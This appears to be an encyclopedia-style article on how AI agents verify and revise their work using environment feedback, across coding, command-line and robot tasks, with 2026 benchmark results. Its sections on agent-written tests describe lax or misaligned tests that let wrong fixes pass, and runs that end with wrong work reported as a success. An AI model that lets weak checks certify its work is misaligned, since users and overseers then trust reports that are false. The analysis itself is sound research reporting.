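# AI agents that check and correct their own work using feedback from the environment

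## How an agent acts, checks and revises

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, code or robot commands and gets feedback from its environment after each action. Agents now write and debug software, operate desktop programs and phones, and control robot arms. Many run on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, including code and commands. Agents make mistakes, often with nobody watching, so much of their usefulness depends on whether they detect and correct them before they stop. They usually do this in a loop of acting, looking at the result, judging whether the action worked, and revising.

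### One run from start to finish

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a short example in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* The agent, running on the model GLM-5.2, had a command line and a file containing an unfinished proof that n + m = m + n. The proof was in Coq, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agent had to fill two gaps and compile the file.

The agent wrote a complete proof and ran the compiler. The compiler stopped at line 13 without producing a compiled file because it could not match S(m′ + 0 + 0) with S(m′ + 0), where S means "the next number after". The agent attributed the error to a rewriting step used in the wrong direction. The step had replaced m′ with m′ + 0 on both sides of an equation, leaving one side with an extra "+ 0". The agent replaced this step with one that applied the same assumption directly and compiled again. This run returned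 an exit status of 0 and produced a compiled file, and the agent stopped.

That run illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The compiler's error text and the file listing are observations, and the full record of actions and observations is the trajectory. The first full proof, which was wrong, is a candidate, meaning a complete attempt at the task that can be marked right or wrong. The validator is whatever judges a candidate or an action. Here, the model that wrote the proof also judged it, using the compiler's output, which is called self-validation. Papers also call the validator a verifier, critic, evaluator or judge, and *VReAct* (2026) points out that "verification" in this literature covers anything from self-critique to formal proof.

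The benchmark measured success with a reference evaluator that the agent could not see. Luo and colleagues replayed the run in a fresh environment up to the first candidate and applied the evaluator there. The first candidate failed, and the final version passed.

### The loop in notation

Write $x$ for the task, $s_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$, and $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ for everything the agent has done and observed so far. The model's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next action. One turn of the loop is then

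$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, h_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \quad o_{t+1} \sim O(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}), \quad v_{t+1} = V(x, h_{t+1}).$$

The agent picks an action, which changes the world, and receives an observation in return. The validator $V$ then computes a verdict: continue, revise or stop. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computer and robot agents, uses the same structure with a finer set of verdicts: continue, success, retry, replan and fail.

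The reference evaluator is a function $R^*(x, s)$ that returns 1 if state $s$ satisfies the task and 0 if not. It takes the state as input, whereas $V$ has only the history. After an agent lists a directory, for example, the history shows that a file exists but not what is in it. Some papers don't make this distinction. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) treats the interaction history as the state, which is convenient for the mathematics of training but hides the cause of most wrong verdicts, which is that the history leaves out part of the state.

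Working software often has no separate component for $V$. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents a loop in which the model requests tool calls and the software runs them and returns the results. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which serves as the verdict "stop". In the company's example, the agent runs a test suite and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests successfully, and writes a closing message. A developer can cap the number of turns or the spending; without a cap, the run lasts until the model finishes on its own.

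A candidate is right or wrong, and the validator passes it or flags it, which gives four outcomes:

| | Validator passes it | Validator flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate right** | correct pass | false alarm |
| **Candidate wrong** | false acceptance | detected error |

Luo and colleagues add a category for checks that crash or time out. A false acceptance can end the run with wrong work reported as a success. A false alarm can also do harm, because it sends the agent back to revise work that was already right, and the revision may break it.

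The error detection rate is the share of wrong candidates that the validator flags, $\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{wrong})$. It is easily confused with the probability that a passed candidate is right, $\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})$, which also depends on how many candidates were right to begin with. Suppose 70 of 100 candidates are wrong, and the validator flags 60% of the wrong ones and passes 90% of the right ones. It passes 28 wrong candidates and 27 right ones, so a passed candidate has about a 49% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but Luo and colleagues measured similar ones in command-line agents.

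### What a verdict can rest on

An agent gets some feedback without checking for it, such as when a command prints an error, a page does not load, or a gripper closes on nothing. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which the experimenters let an agent run into an error, then either left the message in view or hid it. In all nine cases with the message visible, the error did not recur at the next action, while in all nine with it hidden, the agent ran another command and got the same error. Nine cases are few, but the pattern is what one would expect if the message contained information the model could not supply for itself.

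The agent has to gather other evidence itself by running checks of its own design, such as compiling the file, trying the program on an input, or querying the server it has just configured. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a system that uses the office suite LibreOffice to recalculate the agent's work, which exposes defects that the process that generated the work could not detect.

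A check that an agent devises itself is weak because it relies on the agent's own understanding of the task. *VReAct* points out that fixed, rule-based checks pass any error their rules do not cover. In the Coq run, the compiler confirmed that the proof proved the theorem as written in the file. If the agent had altered the theorem while rewriting the file, the compiler could still have returned 0. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents must write a checking program without access to the real one, and they can test it only on sample solutions they make up themselves. An agent that misreads a requirement can build the same mistake into both the program and the samples.

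The tests that agents write for themselves may contribute little to solving tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,000 recorded runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of all tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one, so the agents were using them largely to see what the code was doing. When the researchers reworded the prompt to encourage or discourage test writing in four of the models, the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. Agents can also check their work by running a project's existing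 tests or trying things at the command line, so these results are evidence against using test files to measure checking, not against checking itself.

A model can also reread its work and form an opinion of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a parser because it has concluded that empty fields should be removed. Rereading the request may only reinforce that interpretation, but a failing test in which an empty field must keep its position is a counterexample and gives the agent a specific assumption to revise. In the notation above, the model computes its opinion from $x$ and $h_t$, which it already had, whereas an observation depends on the state, which the agent knows only in part, so the agent can't be sure of the result in advance. Luo and colleagues therefore did not count a remark such as "looks correct" as verification.

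Rereading its work can still help an agent, because further computation can expose a mistake even without new information. For example, someone who adds up the same numbers again may find an error.

An agent still has to interpret evidence from outside, and it can get this wrong. Jarmak lists ways in which an exit status of 0 misleads: a test runner may return it after finding no tests to run, and a chain of commands may discard an earlier command's failure. A test with a wrong expected value is worse, since each revision moves the work further from correct behaviour while the loop appears to converge. An agent may also miss the evidence altogether. Luo and colleagues instructed their annotators to record an exposed error whenever printed output contradicted the task, even if the agent at first failed to notice.

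### ReAct, Self-Refine and the case against self-correction

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set the standard form for alternating between thinking, acting and observing. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with one to six worked examples that alternated written thoughts, actions and observations. A thought changes nothing outside the model, so it produces no observation; it only adds text to the context for the next step.

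On Fever, a test of whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct with a search tool scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, it scored slightly lower than reasoning alone, at 27.4% against 29.4%. ReAct made larger gains in interactive settings, beating trained systems by 34 percentage points in a text game of household tasks and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. The researchers also sorted a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures more often came from faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same steps.

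Researchers dispute why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced its performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and found that trivial changes, such as substituting synonyms, disrupted it. Agents still use the format, and Anthropic's loop is recognisably the same. However, ReAct had no separate step for judging a finished answer.

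Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, added one, and left out the environment. A single model $M$ writes an answer $y_0$, comments on it, and rewrites it in the light of the comments:

$$fb_t = M(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, fb_0, \dots, y_t, fb_t),$$

for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks the gain averaged about 20 percentage points. It was very uneven. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies, which rested on preference judgements, went from 25.4 to 74.6; its score on mathematics went from 92.9 to 93.1. In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

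Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined that last point in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Some earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems, including the one that introduced Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes itself notes after a failure. Huang and colleagues noticed that these experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Right answers were therefore never revised, so revision could not lower the score. They reran the procedure (answer, review, answer again) with and without the key, and called the version without it intrinsic self-correction. The figures below show the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

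| | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised once, no key | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than a wrong one right. The proposed explanation was that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. However, part of the loss in accuracy came from the wording of the review prompt. After one review, the accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K with the default prompt, which asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% with a prompt that asked it to verify the answer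 and explain.

The researchers also tested two methods against fairer baselines. Copies of a model that debated one another scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. One of Self-Refine's successes, writing text that includes every word on a list, depended on a vague first prompt. When the researchers stated the requirement at the outset, a single pass reached 81.8% coverage, above the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

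The core finding, that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable, has held up, and Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, and *AhaPro* (2026) both still cite it. Huang and colleagues had themselves recommended outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and results from agents support this. Across ten command-line agents, Luo and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 32% at the first complete candidate to 57% at the end of the run. The comparison did not include runs without feedback, so some of the rise may come from the extra work alone.

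The "cannot" in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper holds less well for newer models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with such models and found gains in most cases. The largest were on satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. A second look removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of only 1.3 percentage points. The study also did not compare a second look with majority voting, a comparison Huang and colleagues had said any such claim should include. The evidence as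 of 2026 suggests that rereading helps where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

Training can also change how a model responds when it rechecks its work. *AhaPro* cites SCoRe, a method that trains self-correction by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a rule computes a reward for each, and an update to the model's weights makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. The reward can simply be $R^*(x, s_T)$, the 1 or 0 that the reference evaluator gives at the end of the run. Where no such test exists, something else has to compute the reward, and the model learns to do whatever increases it.

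## What the environment sends back, and in what form

A reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a run is enough for training, but an agent in the middle of a task needs to know what its last action did. Environments return this information in several forms, and two studies of robot control compared them. In both, a model writes a program, a robot runs it, usually in simulation, and the model uses the feedback to improve the program. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied whether the feedback came as text or as images. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied what a written report contained. Robots are a hard case because no error message appears when a cube falls, whereas a compiler returns one when something is wrong with the code.

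### Five kinds of feedback

The easiest feedback to get is a program's output, along with the error trace if it crashes. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, a robot arm had to hang a wrench on a hook. The program stopped at its reaching step and reported that the hand was 109 mm from the commanded grasp position. This message located the failure well, but only because the program contained a check at that point. A program that runs to the end but does the wrong thing produces no error trace. Among the final programs' failures, 49% were placement errors, and 93% of those came from programs that finished without an error while the object was in the wrong place. An error message can also point to the wrong cause. On two tasks, a simple colour matcher replaced the usual segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to a named object. When the matcher received a query it could not handle,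 it returned an error about missing model files, which no edit to the program could fix.

An agent can add its own diagnostics by printing intermediate values. In a cube-stacking task of Fu and colleagues, a program printed where it had found the red cube and where it planned to grip it. The two positions were about 65 cm apart, and the planned grip was close to the robot's base. The next program checked whether the planned grip lay within 20 cm of the base and, if so, used the cube's position instead. Printing exposes only the values the agent thought to print, and those values are estimates. In another set of tasks, the segmentation model often marked a can of tomato sauce when the program requested alphabet soup, and coordinates computed from the wrong object can look normal.

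A camera image can reveal things nobody thought to measure. When feedback included images, Chen and colleagues instructed the agent to look at one before diagnosing anything, since it might show an object resting on a lid or a hand pressed into a fixture. But an ordinary image doesn't give exact distances, and the robot may block the view.

Alternatively, a second model can describe the image in words, picking out what matters for the task. For example, before a robot stacked two cubes and a tennis ball "as high as you can", the second model wrote that the cubes had flat surfaces and that the ball would probably have to go on top. An agent that reads only the text misses anything the description leaves out.

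Finally, the environment can send back state readings: joint angles, gripper opening, forces and, in a simulator, the exact position of every object. These are precise, but a real robot has to estimate object positions from its cameras. The agent also can't determine from precise numbers alone what counts as success. In an early run by Chen and colleagues, the readings showed a USB-C plug 12.8 mm inside its socket and 0.2 mm off its axis, but the attempt scored zero because the task required letting go of the plug and the gripper was still holding it. Once the instructions stated that requirement, the next four training attempts all succeeded.

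### Text against images

Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them released in 2025, on seven core tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. Each model wrote Python programs, with 100 trials per task in each tier of the benchmark. Four tiers allowed only one program per trial. In the other four, M1 to M4, the agent could read the feedback and write further programs, without the scene being reset between programs.

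| Tier | Feedback after each program | Functions the program can call |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | printed output and error traces | high-level, such as "find a grip for the red cube" |
| M2 | as M1, plus the current camera image | high-level |
| M3 | as M1, plus a written description of what changed | high-level |
| M4 | as M3 | low-level, such as segmenting an image or computing joint angles |

The descriptions in M3 and M4 came from a "visual differencing module", a separate vision-language model that compares images and outputs text.

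Text feedback (M1) raised success over a single program in most models. Adding the raw image (M2) lowered success below M1. Replacing the image with a description (M3) gave the best results of the three on all tasks. Fu and colleagues published these rates only as charts, without numbers, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps. With Google's Gemini-3-Pro, the low-level functions of M4 did better than a single program written with high-level functions, and could match M3.

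Fu and colleagues suggest that models did worse in M2 because they rarely train on code and images of physical tasks together, and so have trouble using the images while writing code. They did not test this hypothesis. M2 differs from M1 only in adding the image, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the image made results worse, whatever the cause. It covers only the models that accept images, though, and newer ones may do better.

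The comparison of M2 with M3 is much less controlled. An M2 agent gets only the current image, while the describing model in M3 can compare it with the previous one. The description takes an extra model call used only to examine the images, and it includes a judgment of whether the task is complete. The describing model was also always Gemini-3-Pro, chosen as the strongest available, even when a much weaker model wrote the code. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain. Showing the coding model both images would have been a fairer test of text against images, and so would trying weaker describing models. The researchers left the tests of weaker describing models to others.

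In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that visual differencing is flawed because it still relies on a vision-language model to compare frames, and such models are poor at counting, judging depth and working out spatial relations. The coding agent cannot tell a wrong description of the scene from a right one. The paper promotes a rival system, in which the agent records the scene as code that a separate program can check, but the objection does not depend on that system, because turning an image into text moves the perceptual error to another model without removing it.

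### One turn with visual differencing

In one trial on a real robot arm, the instruction was to place the blue cube on top of the yellow cube. The camera image showed a tower with green on top, yellow in the middle and blue at the bottom. The instruction didn't mention the green cube or that the blue cube was holding up the other two.

The describing model received the instruction and this image. It wrote that the blue cube was at the bottom of the stack, and that the robot would probably have to remove the green cube and then the yellow one before rearranging them. The coding model received this text and wrote a program with four steps: put the green cube 20 cm to one side, put the yellow cube 20 cm to the other, pick up the blue cube, and place it on the yellow one. The program took a new camera reading after each of the first two moves because the cubes had moved.

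From the second turn on, the describing model receives the previous and current images and writes what has changed and whether the task is complete. The coding model reads this alongside the program's output and errors, then either declares the task finished or writes another program. In a simulated trial, the gripper closed on a red cube but rose without it. In addition to reading the feedback, the coding model wrote a program to measure whether the cube had been lifted. The program segmented the cube in a new image, converted its pixels into points in space and averaged their height, counting anything above 15 cm as lifted. If the cube was still on the table, the program opened the gripper, moved the arm out of the camera's way, took another image, planned a new grasp and lifted. Fu and colleagues found that visual feedback made such measurements less necessary but that agents kept making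 them.

Fu and colleagues used these findings to build CaP-Agent0, which combines visual differencing and low-level functions with a library of nine helper functions collected from earlier successful programs. Several models together write nine candidate programs or decisions, and one model merges these into a final version. The system's success rates were 100% on the spill, 98% on stacking, 97% on lifting a cube, 89% on restacking, 74% on the two-arm lift, 20% on the handover and 0% on the peg, an average of 68.3%. Programs the researchers wrote by hand averaged 88.5% in a single run, after weeks of debugging for the hardest tasks.

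In a separate household simulation, robots picking up a radio often drove so close that they lost sight of it. CaP-Agent0 did better because it could look again and back off for a better view. It succeeded in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for human-written code and 24% for a single generated program.

Some of CaP-Agent0's failures came from misjudging whether the task was complete. The researchers tried a stricter prompt, in which they told the agent to distrust printed output, treat the described changes as possibly inaccurate, and count missing evidence as failure. Average success fell to 65.4%.

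### What a written report should contain

Chen and colleagues studied in simulation which kind of text feedback to give an agent, as one part of a project with about 28,000 robot runs. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote a program for one of five tasks: hanging a wrench on a hook, dropping two syringes into a disposal box, meshing a gear, inserting a USB-C plug, or threading a cable past two pegs into a port. The program ran on four training layouts, software turned the recordings into a written report, and the agent revised the program, up to five times. Results on five other layouts determined which version to keep, and the score came from ten more layouts on which the agent never got feedback.

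For each step of the program, the fullest version of the report listed what the step returned, where things ended up, and what was touching or holding what. It gave positions relative to the objects and named the parts that matter, such as the ring of the wrench. Each of the other versions changed one aspect of this report. All versions started from the same first program and recordings, so only the report differed. The table shows the success rate on the ten unseen layouts, in percent.

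| Feedback report | Average | Wrench | Syringes | Gear | USB-C | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 52 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 |
| *Changes in time* | | | | | | |
| By robot motion instead of program step | 36 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Start and end of the attempt only | 25 | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| *Changes in space* | | | | | | |
| Without named parts | 40 | 63 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 27 |
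| World coordinates only | 30 | 25 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 13 |
| *Outcome and errors only* | 19 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| *First program, before feedback* | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The wrench task explains most of the effect of how finely feedback is divided in time. The arm missed the hook because the program had misjudged the position of the ring much earlier. An agent that received only the start and end of each attempt kept rewriting the final reach, where the miss became visible, and its success rate reached only 7%. With a report for every step, the agent could find the bad estimate, and success reached 90%. A report organised by robot motion is finer in one sense, but it omits the step of finding the ring because that step involves no motion.

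One failed grasp shows how the spatial descriptions differ. In world coordinates, the gripper had closed 12.3 cm from the centre of the wrench, in a direction measured relative to the room. Relative to the wrench, it had closed 12.2 cm along the handle. With parts named, it had closed 4.8 cm from the ring, which has to go over the hook. World coordinates were enough to work out the gripper's place on the handle, but the agent often failed to do the conversion or to use the result to decide what to do.

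Adding text did not help by itself. Success averaged 11% with a report that gave all the numbers but left out statements about contact (for example, that the wrench never moved with the hand), compared with 19% for a report one-sixth as long that gave only the outcome. Across eight versions of the report, the rank correlation between length and success was only 0.24.

The averages are more trustworthy than the single cells. Chen and colleagues give no spread for these results, and in their comparison of models, the standard deviation over five runs of one model on the wrench task was as high as 43 points. The syringe results run against the trend, with 90% for the start-and-end report and 50% for the full one. The researchers point out that a syringe lying across the opening is visible at the end anyway, which explains why the short report was enough but not why the full one did worse. Scoring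 may explain some of the difference, because they marked some of the full-report runs under an earlier rule that gave one mark per attempt instead of one per syringe, which probably lowers the 50%. The bare outcome did best on the cable task, where no version of the report included contact with the cable because the simulator's contact record left it out.

### What makes feedback usable

Feedback has to arrive while the agent can still act on it. In the benchmark of Fu and colleagues, the agent gets no feedback until its program has finished running, and by then a can may already have tipped over. Better feedback also takes longer. Stacking trials with Gemini-3-Pro averaged 61 seconds with text alone and 114 seconds with visual differencing. The researchers suspect that tasks such as inserting a peg need continuous feedback during contact, and suggest leaving that part to a vision-language-action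 model, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. One such model produces a new batch of motions in about 73 milliseconds. However, delay is probably not the only reason for the 0% success rate on peg insertion. The human-written programs also ran from start to finish without revision, yet they averaged 88.5% over seven tasks, so they must have inserted the peg at least some of the time.

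Feedback also has to point to the right cause of a failure, which is harder when several things can fail at once. Fu and colleagues faced this problem when training a small coding model by reinforcement learning. With realistic perception, a correct program could fail because the camera estimate was off, and the reward would penalize good code. They trained on exact simulator positions instead, and success at lifting a cube with realistic perception rose from 25% to 80%. The feedback must also apply to the program the agent is about to edit. Chen and colleagues noticed in pilot runs that agents kept building on an edit even after learning that it had made things worse. Their software therefore restored the earlier program and began the next report with a notice that the failures described came from the discarded one.

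How precise the feedback needs to be depends on the error. The USB-C socket left 0.15 mm of clearance on each side of the plug, so a sentence saying that the plug is at the socket is too imprecise to help align it. When feedback was divided over time, the useful unit was a single decision, because that is what the agent can change.

Even feedback that meets these conditions does not guarantee a repair. Chen and colleagues gave every model they compared the full report and some expert-written code. Over two rounds of revision, Claude Opus 5 went from 45% to 74%, while GPT-6 Astra went from 43% to 48%.

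## Checking code and command-line work

A coding agent can check its work more directly than a robot can, because most of what it changes is a file or a process that another command can inspect. In one run that Luo and colleagues describe, the agent wrote a script to wait for a PostgreSQL database to start and then launch a web service. The script extracted the database's name from a web-style address. When the agent tested it on an address with a port number, it got the error that database "db:5432" did not exist, because the script had mistaken the host and port for the name. The agent replaced that part of the script, then checked that the script kept retrying while the database was down and ran the next command once the database was up.

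Agents also write tests, inspect the files they produce and query the system, but these checks all rely on the agent's own understanding of the task and its environment. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of models from 2025 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one run, the agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. When it got the message "sudo: not found", which means only that a program is missing, it concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder under its home directory instead. Its final check showed that the folder's access rules were all in place, but the folder was in the wrong location.

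Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of failure, at 30.7%. The error that decided the outcome came early, at step 7 in the median run, but the first visible sign of trouble didn't appear until around step 16. In one case, a command to change directory failed without printing anything, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before an error message exposed the problem 21 steps later.

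### Tests that share the code's mistake

Chen and colleagues collected test files that agents wrote on SWE-bench Verified, and more than half of the assertions in them compared a result with one exact expected value. To write such an assertion, the agent has to know the right answer, so if it misreads the task, it can make the same mistake in both the code and the test.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, give an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which was leaving out brackets around some denominators and so changing the meaning of formulas. The correct fix repaired the faulty condition in the printing code. A plausible wrong fix left that condition alone and simplified the formula before printing. The researchers compared three tests:

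| Test | What it checks | Correct fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | exact output on two formulas | passes | fails |
| Lax | output differs from the known bad output | passes | passes |
| Misaligned | output equals the simplified formula | fails | passes |

All three tests fail on the original code. If an agent writes the wrong fix and either the lax or the misaligned test, that test will therefore fail before the change and pass after it, which looks like success.

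To find out how often this happens, the researchers had an agent running on GPT-5-mini write a fix and a test together for each of 433 issues. Both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. The researchers take this as a sign that the fix and test share a misreading of the issue. This is weak evidence on its own, since a difficult issue makes both errors more likely anyway. Whatever the cause, 80 of the 166 issues with a wrong fix had a test that accepted both the correct fix and the wrong one.

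In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) controlled for difficulty by keeping the faulty program the same and changing only the context given to the model. They collected wrong solutions to Python exercises from five models, leaving out faults that were easy to expose. Models then wrote tests, either in the conversation that already contained the faulty code or in a new session with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written with the faulty code in the conversation detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone.

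A new session did not help if the prompt included the faulty code. Detection was then 13.2 percentage points lower than with the description alone, and adding the description to the code improved it by only 1.9 points. The models were apparently taking the expected results from the code they were supposed to test. Writing more tests didn't solve this; when Claude Haiku 4.5 was prompted to review its tests, their number rose from 4,374 to 7,789, but they still detected fewer faults than the tests written from the description. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, did not explain the difference either. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

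Good tests help agents solve more issues. When Tan and colleagues gave an agent tests that other systems had written in advance, rigorous tests raised the share of issues solved from 67.3% to 75.8%. Where the tests were lax, the share stayed at 69.5%, and where they were misaligned, it fell from 44.5% to 40.9%. A mixture of these effects may explain why Chen and colleagues found no significant change when they encouraged or discouraged test writing. With GPT-5.2, the total stayed at 359 solved issues, but 27 previously unsolved issues were solved and 27 previously solved ones were not.

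Tan and colleagues also built a system in which the agent writes a test before touching the code. After the agent writes a fix, a model produces deliberately flawed variants of it, and the agent tightens the test if too many of them pass. This raised the share of issues solved from 61.4% to 69.4% and the cost per issue from $0.56 to $0.84. The full gain required both steps, as writing the test first gave 61.0% on its own and tightening gave 62.4%.

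### Ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Luo and colleagues measured how well agents judge their own work when they can check it however they like. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and six Qwen models of various sizes. All used Terminus-2, simple software that gives a model one terminal and does not tell it to check its work.

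The researchers used three language models to label the runs, including GLM-5.2, which was also among the ten tested. Without access to the benchmark's score, each model identified the command that completed the first candidate, whether the agent checked that candidate, and whether the checks exposed an error. The researchers used the majority label. They then replayed each run in a clean environment up to the first candidate and scored that candidate with the reference evaluator, as with the Coq proof.

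| Measure | Definition | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification attempted | share of candidates the agent checks | 99.53% | 98.1–100% |
| Error detection rate | share of wrong candidates flagged | 61.43% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error signals correct | share of flagged candidates that are wrong | 92.65% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Correct pass rate | share of right candidates passed | 90.25% | 86.8–93.1% |
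| Pass reliability | share of passed candidates that are right | 51.52% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Repair success rate | share of correctly flagged candidates right at the end | 49.36% | 23.7–75.7% |

Nearly all the agents' checks gave a usable result, so their weaknesses were in what they checked and how they responded. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points from the first candidate to the final answer, ranging from 14.6 to 36.5 points across models. Models' repair success rates correlated almost perfectly with their final accuracy (r = 0.98). This is partly to be expected, because successful repairs raise final accuracy and stronger models are likely to do better on both.

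A "pass" in this study can mean very little, because merely listing a file and finding that it existed counted as a pass as long as nothing else contradicted the task. The error detection rate may overstate how many errors the agents noticed, since it includes errors that appeared in the output but went unnoticed. Some of the failed repairs may therefore be cases in which the agent didn't realise there was an error.

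The labels are also somewhat noisy. On 20 runs that people had checked, the three labelling models were fully correct between 77% and 87% of the time. The reference evaluator can be wrong too. According to Snorkel AI's benchmark page, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, this version corrected problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, including some whose instructions did not match their tests.

### What a pass is worth

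Suppose the agents produce 100 first candidates, of which 31 are right and 69 are wrong. Applying the average rates gives roughly these numbers:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Wrong | 27 | 42 | 69 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The agents then repair 21 of the 42 wrong candidates they caught. The table uses 31 to fit the averages, though the measured average was 31.93%. Averages over ten models don't combine exactly, so the table illustrates the results rather than reproducing any one agent's record.

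As in the invented example given earlier, a passed candidate is about as likely to be wrong as right, because most candidates were wrong to begin with. Bayes' rule shows how that combines with the quality of the checks:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})} \approx \frac{31}{69}\times\frac{0.90}{0.39}\approx 1.05.$$

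A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by about 2.3, whatever the starting odds. If 90 of the 100 candidates had been right, a candidate that passed the same checks would have been about 95% likely to be right. A flag is stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by about 6.

This also explains why passes from Qwen3.5-9B were less reliable than those from GPT-5.5, a much larger model, even though Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its wrong candidates. It caught 69.8% of them, compared with 49.6% for GPT-5.5, so its passes raised the odds that a candidate was right by a factor of about 3.1, compared with 1.8. But only 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's first candidates were right, compared with 49% of GPT-5.5's. As a result, only 30% of the candidates Qwen3.5-9B passed were right, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. Stronger models may catch a smaller share of their errors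 because they make fewer obvious ones, though the study did not test this.

An agent can still correct a wrong candidate after it passes the first checks. The study's verdicts cover only the first round of checks, up to the first repair, and agents often keep working after that. Per 100 runs, GPT-5.5 would start with about 49 right candidates and repair about 19 of the wrong ones it flagged, for a total of 68. Its final accuracy was 78.65%, so it must have corrected roughly ten of the 26 or so errors that its first checks missed.

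Newer models score higher on these tasks. Vals AI's leaderboard *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% in October 2026 with the same Terminus-2 software, higher than all ten agents in the study. The makers of Terminal-Bench consider many of the older tasks saturated and have released harder ones. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports a score of 65.8% for the same model on version 4.1. If the model's first candidates are also worse on the harder tasks, the solutions that pass its own checks will be less likely to be correct, even if it checks its work just as well.

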